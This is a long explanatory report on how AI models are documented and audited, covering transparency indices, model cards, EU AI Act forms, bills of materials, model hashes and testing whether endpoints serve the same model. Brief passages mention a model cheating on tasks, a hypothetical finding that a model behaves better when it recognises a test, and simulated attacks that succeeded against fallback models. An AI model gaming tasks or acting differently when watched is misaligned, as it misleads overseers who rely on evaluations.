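The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers everything that developers of large general-purpose models disclose, not just their cards. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton check each company against 100 indicators, on topics from training data to the effects of a model after release. They ask each company for a report on its own disclosures, and gather the information themselves if the company doesn't supply one. For the December 2025 edition, they had to gather it for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

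The scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) run from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, or 40 according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers revised the indicators in 2025, made several of them stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

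Mamirov and colleagues published their own scores in the same month, and xAI scored about 80%, near the top. They gave the most weight to safety tests and severe risks, used three language models to judge the documents, and may have looked at different xAI models. Their scheme also awards no points for interpretability, so a developer could get full marks without reporting any. An auditor who sees a transparency score in a file needs the list of indicators used to calculate it.

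### Test scores without their settings

Test results are the core of a card, but most of the tests can't be rerun exactly from what is on record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. To repeat a test of a language model, an outsider needs settings such as the prompt wording, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice. At least one such basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. Where both the developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. The results came from a shared repository, so some of the missing settings may be public elsewhere.

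The missing settings matter because a model's score can depend on who runs the test. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Usually this comparison is impossible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test.

Model names are also inconsistent. The same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places, so Reuel and colleagues had to build a system to match names before they could compare anything.

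### Two public bodies that ask for explanations

The Office of Data Governance and Analytics in the US state of Virginia has an *AI Model Card*, subtitled "AI Explainability Template", to complete for each AI model and attach to its entry in an AI registry. Most of it resembles an ordinary model card, but it also has a section for "feature importance scores", which describe how much each input matters to the model overall, and another for "feature contribution scores", which explain an individual decision.

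The second box is oddly placed, because the form has only one such box for a model that may make thousands of decisions. The form has no space for which decision the scores explain, what the input was, what the model decided, or the method, settings and baseline used. The two auditors who chose different baselines for the same applicant would write "3 and 3" and "1.5 and 4.5", with nowhere to record that their baselines differed.

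The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the opposite approach and asked mainly about methods. Its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, as it stood in April 2024, had a long list of things an organisation might document. According to the ICO's *Documentation*, these included the techniques and software used to explain a model that is hard to interpret, possibly with detailed specifications, and how staff turn the statistical output into plain language. Blattner and colleagues could not test that last step for US credit letters. Organisations were also to track every update to the model, so that they could explain how "that particular version" reached a decision and why another version might have decided differently.

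This comes closer to an explanation record than anything in the original model card. However, the ICO let each organisation choose what to document and did not prescribe a format, so two organisations could both follow the guidance and produce files with no fields in common.

| Entry | Could someone else check it? |
|---|---|
| Virginia: current version and repository | Yes, with access to the repository, if the version label points to exact files |
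| Virginia: accuracy, precision and recall | Only with the test data, for which the form has no box |
| Virginia: feature importance scores | Not from the form, which omits the method and the data |
| Virginia: feature contribution scores | Not from the form, which also omits the decision they explain |
| ICO: history of model updates | Yes, if the organisation also keeps the old versions |
| ICO: specifications of explanation tools | Yes, by running the tool again on the same model and input |
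| ICO: method of translation into plain language | Yes, by comparing the tool's output with what the person received |

Virginia asks for scores but not the method, and the ICO, which does ask for the method, sets no fixed place for the scores. A third proposal, the "explainability card" in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), has one section describing an explanation method and another reporting how well it did on chosen measures. An auditor could use such a card to judge whether a lender had picked a sensible method, but would still need a separate record of what the method produced for each applicant.

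### Interpretability evidence in system cards

At least one leading developer's system card includes interpretability research, which studies the inside of a model. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for five leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and mention interpretability studies only for Claude 4.5. Its developer, Anthropic, also reported on the model's attempts to score well on tasks by cheating.

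Suppose a developer reports in a system card that one of the model's internal features is active when the model appears to recognise a test, and that suppressing this feature raised the rate of misbehaviour from 2% to 9% of test conversations. This would suggest that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and that ordinary tests therefore make it look safer than it is. An outsider would need everything in the table to rerun the experiment.

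| What a rerun needs | Could the developer put it in a public card? |
|---|---|
| The exact weights of the model | No, but it could print a hash of them |
| The second network used to find features, and the feature's number in it | The number, yes; the network would be a separate download |
| The test conversations | Yes, unless it wants to keep them out of later training data |
| Where in the model, and how strongly, the researchers suppressed the feature | Yes |
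| Temperature, other settings and number of runs | Yes |
| The rule for deciding what counts as misbehaviour, and who or what applied it | Yes |
| Results of suppressing other features by the same amount | Yes |

The last row gives a comparison because suppressing any feature may damage a model a little, and a damaged model may misbehave more. Without the comparison, a reader cannot tell whether this feature has anything to do with recognising tests.

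Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so an outsider could not rerun such an experiment from the card alone, however detailed. The other rows are still worth filling in, because a government institute or contractor with access to the model could use them to repeat the work. It could also compare its copy of the weights with the printed hash to confirm that it was testing the same model. Developers who publish their weights have less excuse for leaving rows blank, because they could fill in every one.

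Even if perfectly documented, a finding of this kind would describe the model's behaviour over many conversations. It could help an auditor interpret one strange answer, but the auditor would still have to check whether the feature was active when the model gave that answer and whether suppressing it would have changed the answer.

### Why cards are still worth having

Cards are quick to write. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, and each took about 40 minutes. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of similar models without new cards, so developers may have some selfish reason to write them. Anyone can read a card without special software. Nearly all of the most downloaded models already have one, so a new requirement could build on existing practice.

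Cards also contain test results broken down by group, which explanations of single decisions lack. Mitchell and colleagues' second example was a classifier that scores online comments for "toxicity". Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version treated the groups more equally. An explanation of one comment's score might show that the word "gay" had raised it. Only tests on many comments from each group could establish that the model had a general problem and that the new version had reduced it.

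Mitchell and colleagues made the main criticism themselves. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results. They also recommended outside audits.

But finding the right card is often the more immediate difficulty for an auditor examining one disputed decision. Mamirov and colleagues note that developers rarely update their documentation when they update a model. The cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read identified models only by basic version numbers and modification dates. If a lender has retrained its model under the same name since refusing an applicant, the card on file may describe the new model rather than the one used for the refusal.

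## The European Union's documentation forms

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to put in a model card. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some documentation, with fines for companies that neglect it.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as software that decides on loan applications. It counts as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and credit assessment, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and other companies build systems on it. Under the Act, a system's "provider" is the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it. A bank that builds credit software for its own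 use is both its provider and its deployer.

### The file on a high-risk system

Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation for the authorities and for the private bodies that certify some systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents in nine points, "as applicable" to the system.

Point 2(b) requires the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a credit scorecard, a provider could meet the last requirement with a table of points for each factor. For a neural network, the requirement is less clear because "parameters" could mean inputs, such as income, or the model's weights, and nobody can describe the relevance of a billion weights one by one. On either reading, the description covers the system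 as a whole, as a model card does, rather than individual decisions.

Two other passages are about understanding outputs. Under point 2(e), the provider assesses which "technical measures" deployers need to interpret the system's outputs. Under point 3, it describes the measures it has put in place, along with the system's accuracy for particular groups of people and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. SHAP software would count as a technical measure, and a red, amber or green light beside the score might too.

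The Annex does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of whether explanations are faithful or stable. An auditor who wants such a test could cite point 2(g), which requires the provider to include test logs and signed, dated test reports, with metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include making the output interpretable, so an authority could argue that a provider who relies on an explanation tool must show how well it works. The provider could answer that the Act names no such test and that "robustness" refers to the system's performance. The dispute would matter because some kinds of explanation, such as circuits, are often unstable.

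Annex IV is stricter about model identity. The provider must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, the intended hardware, and the changes it made over the system's lifetime. It must also describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how it modified them. The provider doesn't have to supply a hash, so a reader has to trust that the version number refers to the same files throughout.

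The Annex is a prose list with no fixed fields. Anyone who wants to compare files by computer must first divide the list into separate items, as the AI Cards project did with an earlier draft. In *General description of the AI system*, the project splits the sentence on third-party components into separate numbered items for the tools and for how the provider used them. Another project could reasonably split it differently.

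Smaller companies may document their systems in a simplified way, but those that do must use a fixed form that the Commission has to draw up. A 2026 amendment extended this option to companies with up to 749 employees, subject to financial limits. Large companies have no such form, so files from small lenders may be easier to compare than files from big banks.

### Logs and instructions for use

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

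Credit systems have no such list. The appliedAI Institute's guide, *Record-keeping*, confirms that the Act does not specify what data to record. One bank might store the full application, the model version and the score, while another stores only times and error messages. An auditor could try to rerun a decision from the first bank's log but not from the second's. The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority would have to argue that the second log does not provide it.

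*Article 13* covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's capability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system has no explanation function could therefore omit this description, but would still have to meet the general transparency requirement. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

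*Article 14*, paragraph 4(c), requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "available" suggests that the standard should rise as tools improve, but the Act doesn't specify how to choose between tools that disagree. The previous line of the article concerns people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could make that worse, which is a good reason to test explanation tools before giving them to staff.

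### The right to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person seriously affected by a decision based on an AI system's output can demand that the deployer provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies to most Annex III systems. The Act sets no format for the explanations, and its wording leaves unclear whether "the main elements" would include a model version or a counterfactual.

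The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR often provides it when credit is refused, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling confirmed for automated assessments. Article 86 may matter more when an employee makes the final decision after looking at a score.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the court's reasoning should also apply to the AI Act. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it calls for official guidelines under which an explanation would cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how the data led to the outcome. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC warns that without guidelines the right could become a formality. The proposed guidelines would make letters to consumers much more informative, but like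 the court's standard, they are meant for consumers rather than auditors.

### New dates and missing standards

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them a few days before then in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

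A system already in use when the requirement takes effect remains exempt unless its design changes significantly. The Act's bans still apply to exempt systems, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank could therefore launch a credit system in November 2027 and run it for years without an Annex IV file.

The Parliament and Council did not change Article 86, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. But the article may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only then. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, so a bank could argue that it has no obligations under Article 86 for a system it already uses. Applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR.

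Late technical standards were among the main reasons for the delay. Harmonised standards are specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Standards for logging and transparency could supply the fields that Articles 12 and 13 lack. But in July 2026, the Parliament and Council still described standards for the high-risk requirements, which include those two articles, as delayed. The law firm Orrick, in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also calls technical standards a major challenge in implementing the Act.

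Providers have no harmonised standards to apply for now. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has applied none must describe its own solutions in detail, and every provider may describe them differently. The new regulation requires more standards, designed to satisfy both the AI Act and product law. It also drops the binding template that the Commission was due to impose for providers' plans to monitor systems after sale. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to tailor their plans to their own organisations.

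### The form for general-purpose models

The law firm Steptoe points out that the duties on general-purpose models were not postponed. Developers can meet them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must document everything the Code's *Model Documentation Form* lists, but may set it out differently.

The form shows which of three audiences each entry is for: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (companies that build systems on the model).

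| Entry | What the developer supplies | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier and the names of public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | A hash, or the web endpoint of a hosted service, "where available" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model dependencies | Any earlier general-purpose models it modified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
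| Total model size | The number of weights | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Decision rationale | How and why it made key choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required software | Names and versions, where applicable | No | No | Yes |

The authenticity entry comes closest to identifying exactly which model someone examined. If the developer distributes the model as files, a hash identifies it. For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, the developer may enter an endpoint, the web address to which customers send requests. An endpoint identifies the service, but the developer can put new weights behind the same address without changing the form.

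Downstream providers don't receive this entry, but they lose less than the table suggests. A company that has downloaded a model can compute the hash itself, though it may have no official value to compare it with. A company that uses a hosted model already knows the address. It lacks a code identifying the exact weights used to answer each request, and the form has no entry for that.

Under "Decision rationale", the developer explains its own decisions, such as why it chose one training method over another. The recommended length is 200 words. The form has no entry for explanations of the model's outputs or for tools that produce such explanations.

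The Code's rules on storage are stronger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the text, signatories must update the documentation when the model changes, keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market, and protect the documentation against unintended alterations. An auditor looking into an old decision should therefore be able to get the form that applied at the time. But the ten-year rule covers only the documentation, so there may no longer be a working copy of the model to check it against.

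The Code's documentation measures, including the form, don't apply to certain models released under free and open-source licences, unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company building on an exempt model may receive no form, but it can keep a copy of the weights, which is more useful for rerunning a decision.

### Who may see the form

Downstream providers automatically receive the information meant for them. They can request more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply, though it can protect its trade secrets. The authorities receive information only when the AI Office requests it, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only entries that are strictly necessary for the task. The Code encourages developers to consider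 publishing some of the information.

Whoever receives the information must keep it confidential. *Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions drawn from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. According to Margoni and King (2026), the Act's rules for these models generally provide sensitive information to small audiences in confidence and information needed for public accountability to everyone. They add that the confidentiality is limited because the directive allows some disclosures in the public interest.

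### A refused loan on a hosted model

Suppose a bank launches a credit system in January 2028, after the new rules have started. A hosted language model reads a year of transactions from each applicant's current account and labels their income "stable" or "irregular". The bank's own scorecard gives 40 points for "stable" and 10 for "irregular", and adds points for other factors. The pass mark is 600.

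In March, an applicant whose income is labelled "irregular" scores 585, and the bank refuses the loan. With a "stable" label, the score would have been 585 − 10 + 40 = 615, so the label decided the outcome. The bank can accurately tell the applicant that irregular income was the reason. But the applicant has had the same job for six years and wants to know what was irregular about the income.

| Fact | Where it should be | Who may see it |
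|---|---|---|
| The role of AI and the main reason | The bank's explanation | The applicant |
| The points and the pass mark | The bank's Annex IV file, point 2(b) | The bank and the authorities |
| The transactions, prompt, label and score | The bank's log, if the bank chose to record them | The bank and the authorities; the applicant can request personal data |
| The hosted model's name | The bank's Annex IV file and the developer's form | The bank and the authorities |
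| The endpoint | The developer's form | The authorities, on request; the bank knows it already |
| The weights that answered in March | No required entry; perhaps the developer's internal records | The developer, and others if a contract or a legal request covers it |
| Why the model chose "irregular" | Nowhere, unless someone runs an experiment | Depends on who runs it |
| The method, settings and tests of that experiment | No prescribed entry; the bank could add them to its Annex IV file | The bank and the authorities, if the bank adds them |

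The bank can investigate the label without access to the weights. It might notice in the transactions that one month's salary arrived three weeks late. It could move that payment to its usual date, resubmit the transactions and see whether the label changes to "stable". This would be a useful counterfactual explanation, provided that the same model is still in use and its outputs are consistent.

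Suppose the applicant complains in September. The bank sends the original, unaltered transactions to the model 20 times and gets "stable" 17 times and "irregular" three times. The model may be the same one as in March, with roughly a 15% chance of labeling any application like this "irregular". If so, the applicant lost the loan partly through bad luck. Or the developer may have replaced the weights over the summer, in which case the September results are little evidence about the March decision. The bank can't tell which from its log, which has only one answer from March, or from the endpoint, which is the same in both cases.

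Asking the authorities for help would probably not settle the matter. The national authority that supervises the bank's system can inspect the Annex IV file and the logs. To see the developer's form, it has to ask the AI Office, which has to ask the developer. Under the amended Act, an equality body that suspects discrimination has to go through the national authority to get the file, which adds another step. The equality body is entitled to documents in a machine-readable format, but for a hosted model, the authenticity entry in the developer's form may be a web address that the bank could have supplied on the first day. The AI Office can ask for additional information, including the developer's record of which weights were running in March, if the developer kept one.

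A contract is more promising. Under Article 25 as the Parliament and Council amended it, a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaches can lead to fines. The bank could ask for notice of every change to the weights, a version code with every answer, and access to old versions for as long as customers can complain. How much it gets will depend on its bargaining power and on how much the law turns out to require. The AI Office is to offer free, voluntary model terms for such contracts, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

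If the bank had bought a finished AI system and turned it into a credit system, the original provider would have to share documentation and known failure modes and give the bank access for testing. But a provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Why the wording is loose

The legislators had reasons to avoid detail. Annex IV has to cover credit scorecards, medical scanners and exam-marking software, and explanation methods change quickly. If the Act had prescribed LIME for every system, lenders with complex models might now be legally required to use a tool that did little better than chance in the tests by Blattner and colleagues. Article 11(3) in DATUREX's copy of the Act lets the Commission amend Annex IV "in light of technical progress", but the Commission would struggle to keep a list of approved methods up to date. Companies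 also have trade secrets to protect, and small ones have little time for paperwork.

These are good arguments against prescribing a method, but weaker ones against a common format. A required field for the method's name, version and settings would still let companies use any method, and new methods could be entered in the same field. Secrecy doesn't rule out standard fields either, because the Model Documentation Form already combines them with different levels of access. For example, companies give the AI Office a more precise figure for a model's size than they give national authorities.

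Without common fields, comparison becomes slow and expensive. If a national authority wanted to know how many of 40 banks tested their explanation tools before using them, it would have to read 40 differently organised files and decide whether each file's passage on "interpretation measures" describes a test. With fixed fields, the authority would know where to look in each file, although the files would still not be fully comparable, as the EU's database of content removals shows.

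## Bills of materials and the identity of a model

Software companies have had to identify exact versions of components for much longer than AI auditors have, because a security flaw often affects one version and not the next. Many now use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of everything a program contains. Several governments want similar lists for AI systems.

### What a bill of materials is for

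Most programs contain components that somebody else wrote, which in turn contain others. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, a hospital or bank has to work out which of its programs include it. If the organization has a software bill of materials (SBOM) listing the components of each program, it can search the lists in minutes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners abroad set out what the lists should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). They want the lists to be thorough enough that readers can rule out being affected by a new flaw if the component isn't listed.

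The entry for each component gives its producer, name, version, licence and dependencies, plus at least one identifier that software can look up in a database. The July 2026 update added the component's hash and the name of the hashing algorithm. Other fields describe the list itself, including who wrote it, when and with what tool.

CISA also asks authors who leave out required information to state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Explanation records could use the same rule. If a bank enters "unknown" under a hosted model's version, an auditor knows to ask the developer, whereas if it enters "withheld", the auditor can ask the bank for access.

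The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires SBOMs for products with digital elements, and US law has required them for certain medical devices since March 2023, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

### The G7's list for AI

CISA's guidance applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for AI that include such fields in May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. The group divides the 50 elements into seven clusters.

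| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, version, date and signature of the list itself |
| System level properties | 9 | Components, flow of data between them, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, hash value, hash algorithm, training |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, hash |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
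| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

None of the 50 elements covers the reasons behind an output. The elements are voluntary, although Morgan Lewis expects customers to start asking for them in contracts and notes that they overlap with Annex IV of the EU's AI Act.

The group considered including an element recording how much an AI system decides or does on its own. This would help a reader estimate the damage if an attacker took control of the system. The group recognised the element's importance but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety rules. It also warned that a bill of materials does little for security unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

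The hash element is ambiguous. The group's example of what to enter is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so two careful authors could enter different hashes for the same model. Other parts that affect a model's answers have no element of their own. The tokenizer type appears only as an example under the model's input and output properties, and input and output filters appear only as an example of a security control. The group does not mention the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. An author could list it as a system component, but CISA's general guidance allows authors to leave out files that are not code.

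### Explanations in SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 group specifies what to list but not the file format. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which treat explanations differently.

SPDX 3.0.1 has a free-text field, *modelExplainability*, for methods that can explain a model's results, such as SHAP and LIME. A lender could enter "We use SHAP" and attach the same file to every model it owns. The entry would not explain any decision or give the baseline and settings that an auditor needs to produce an explanation. Software could confirm only that the field contains text.

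A file can also follow the format's AI rules without any such entry. The conformance rules on SPDX's *AI* page cover only licences. They require each AI package to have exactly one declared licence and one that the file's author has concluded applies.

CycloneDX has had a model card object since version 1.5, published in 2023. It resembles the cards proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, with one part for the model's design and data, one for test results, and one for uses, limits and ethical concerns. The test results are the most structured part, with separate fields for each result's measure, value, data slice and confidence interval, so a program could compare error rates for older men across a thousand models. But the object has no field for explanations in version 1.6.

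SPDX has a field for explanations but doesn't define their structure, and CycloneDX has structured fields for test scores but none for explanations. Neither gap matters much if the explanation record is a separate file. Like a model card, a bill of materials describes a whole model, so it is a good place to record the model's identity but not the reasons behind a single decision. Each explanation record could then refer to that identity without repeating it.

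### What a hash and a signature establish

SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. An auditor who receives a copy of a model can therefore check within minutes whether it is the file the analyst examined. Large models often come in several files, and each needs its own hash.

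A hash alone does not establish where the file came from, since someone who replaced the weights on a website could replace the published hash too. A digital signature deals with this in three steps:

1. The developer computes the hash of the file.
2. The developer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature.
3. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.

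The signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that what the signer wrote is true. CISA makes this distinction for bills of materials, where a valid signature is no evidence that the list is complete.

A hash also depends on how the weights are stored, so it will change if a bank saves the same weights in another file format. Matching hashes are excellent evidence that two parties have the same weights, but a mismatch is only a reason to investigate.

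Even with matching weights, two installations can give different answers to the same question.

| Part | What it does | What can happen if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into numbered units | The same sentence reaches the model as different numbers |
| Chat template | Adds markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends | The model confuses the user's words with its own |
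| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | The model refuses a request it would otherwise have answered |
| Safeguards | Block some requests or send them elsewhere | The user gets no answer, or one from another model |
| Serving software | Runs the model and picks each word from its probabilities | A fault produces wrong or garbled words |

The tokenizer, chat template and system prompt are usually small files or pieces of text, so anyone who has them can hash them along with the weights. The system prompt can greatly affect an audit's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An evaluator who tested the same weights without those instructions would have seen the model handle such requests worse than it does on the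 website.

### One model under two names

Products that share a model can also differ substantially because of their safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, so a hash of the weights could not distinguish them. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

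The previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also had the same weights as each other. Anthropic published scores for both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, where Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis, points out that none of the 66 tasks was about cybersecurity. It puts the standard error of each score at about two points and concludes that the gap is real. With that standard error, two identical systems would differ this much about 7% of the time. Better evidence that the gap is real is Anthropic's footnote, which attributes it to tasks where the company's cyber safeguards intervened.

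When Fable's safeguards intervene, another model may answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, explains how this works. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user receives a notice. In the programming interface that companies use, no other model takes over by default. The same question to Fable can therefore get an answer from Fable, an answer from Opus or no answer, depending on the route. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average.

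Fallback answers are much more common in security tests, where evaluators send suspicious requests. In one set of simulated attacks on Fable 5.1, a fallback model answered 64% of the requests, as paddo reports from the system card. Every successful attack was against a fallback model, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself resulted in one. An evaluator who recorded only the name "Fable 5.1" would have attributed every failure to the wrong model. But a customer judging the product's safety needs the result for the whole product, including the fallback. The record should therefore name both the product and the model that answered.

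A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by June 11 it had altered one group of safeguards so that they would trigger a switch to an Opus model. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card's list of changes, so someone who knew the date of a request could look up which version applied. A record with only "Claude Fable 5, June 2026" would not be precise enough to identify the version.

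### Hosted models and the faults of 2025

Outsiders cannot hash the weights of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. They have only a name and a web address, and neither is tied to particular weights. Some providers offer dated names alongside general ones and promise not to change the model behind a dated name. A dated name is much better for a record, though outsiders have to trust the provider to keep its promise.

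Even a provider that keeps its promise can change a model's answers by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of several Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the faults.

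Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's dates for two faults. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and became more frequent from August 29. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31.

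Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults in the machinery around its models. The model's name stayed the same throughout, and a hash of the weights presumably would have too. Anthropic served Claude through its own interface and two other companies' cloud services, on several kinds of hardware. An auditor investigating a strange Sonnet 4 answer from August 2025 would therefore want to know the exact time of the request, the service it went through and, ideally, the server that handled it. The time alone would let the auditor learn from Anthropic's published account that a fault was possible, but nobody could connect the answer to the fault without it.

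### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An outsider who cannot inspect the weights can still compare outputs. One answer is of little use for this, because a language model picks its words partly at random. But a change to the model usually shifts how often it picks each word, and a statistical test can detect the shift in a large enough sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. It needs a reference sample, which can come from downloaded weights or from the same service at an earlier date. In their main experiments, it works as follows:

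1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used the beginnings of Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. The auditor collects an average of 10 continuations per prompt from each source, or 250 from each, with the same randomness setting and a limit of 50 tokens (the units produced by the tokenizer).
3. For every two continuations of the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token.
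4. The auditor computes a distance between the samples: the average count within the reference sample, plus the average count within the endpoint's sample, minus twice the average count between the two samples.
5. The auditor works out how often a distance this large would arise by chance if both sources were the same. If the answer is less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that they differ.

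For example, suppose that for one prompt the reference model produces "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the endpoint produces "a dog ran off" and "a dog ran home". If each word counts as one token, the two reference continuations match at three positions, as do the two endpoint continuations. The reference continuations don't match the endpoint continuations at any position, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 0 = 6.

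To see whether 6 is unusual, the auditor can compare it with the distances from all three ways of dividing the four continuations into pairs. The original division gives 6. In each of the others, both pairs consist of one "cat" and one "dog" continuation, so the average within each pair is 0. Between the pairs, two of the four comparisons match at three positions and two at none, an average of 1.5, so the distance is 0 + 0 − 2 × 1.5 = −3. One division in three gives a distance as large as the real one, so the auditor cannot rule out chance, although the difference looks obvious. With 250 continuations on each side, there are far more possible divisions, and a real difference is much easier to distinguish from chance.

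Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. Some had hidden statistical marks added to their text, and others had weights rounded to fewer digits, which providers do to save money. The median detection rate was 77.4%, though the test detected the mildest rounding much less often. It detected extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even after one pass through them. It nearly always detected the replacement of one model with another, except between closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

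They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so they had a proper reference. They set the false alarm rate at 1% and, to be lenient, accepted a match with either of two common number formats. The test flagged 11 endpoints, while chance alone would account for about 0.3 (1% of 31). Each audit cost less than a dollar.

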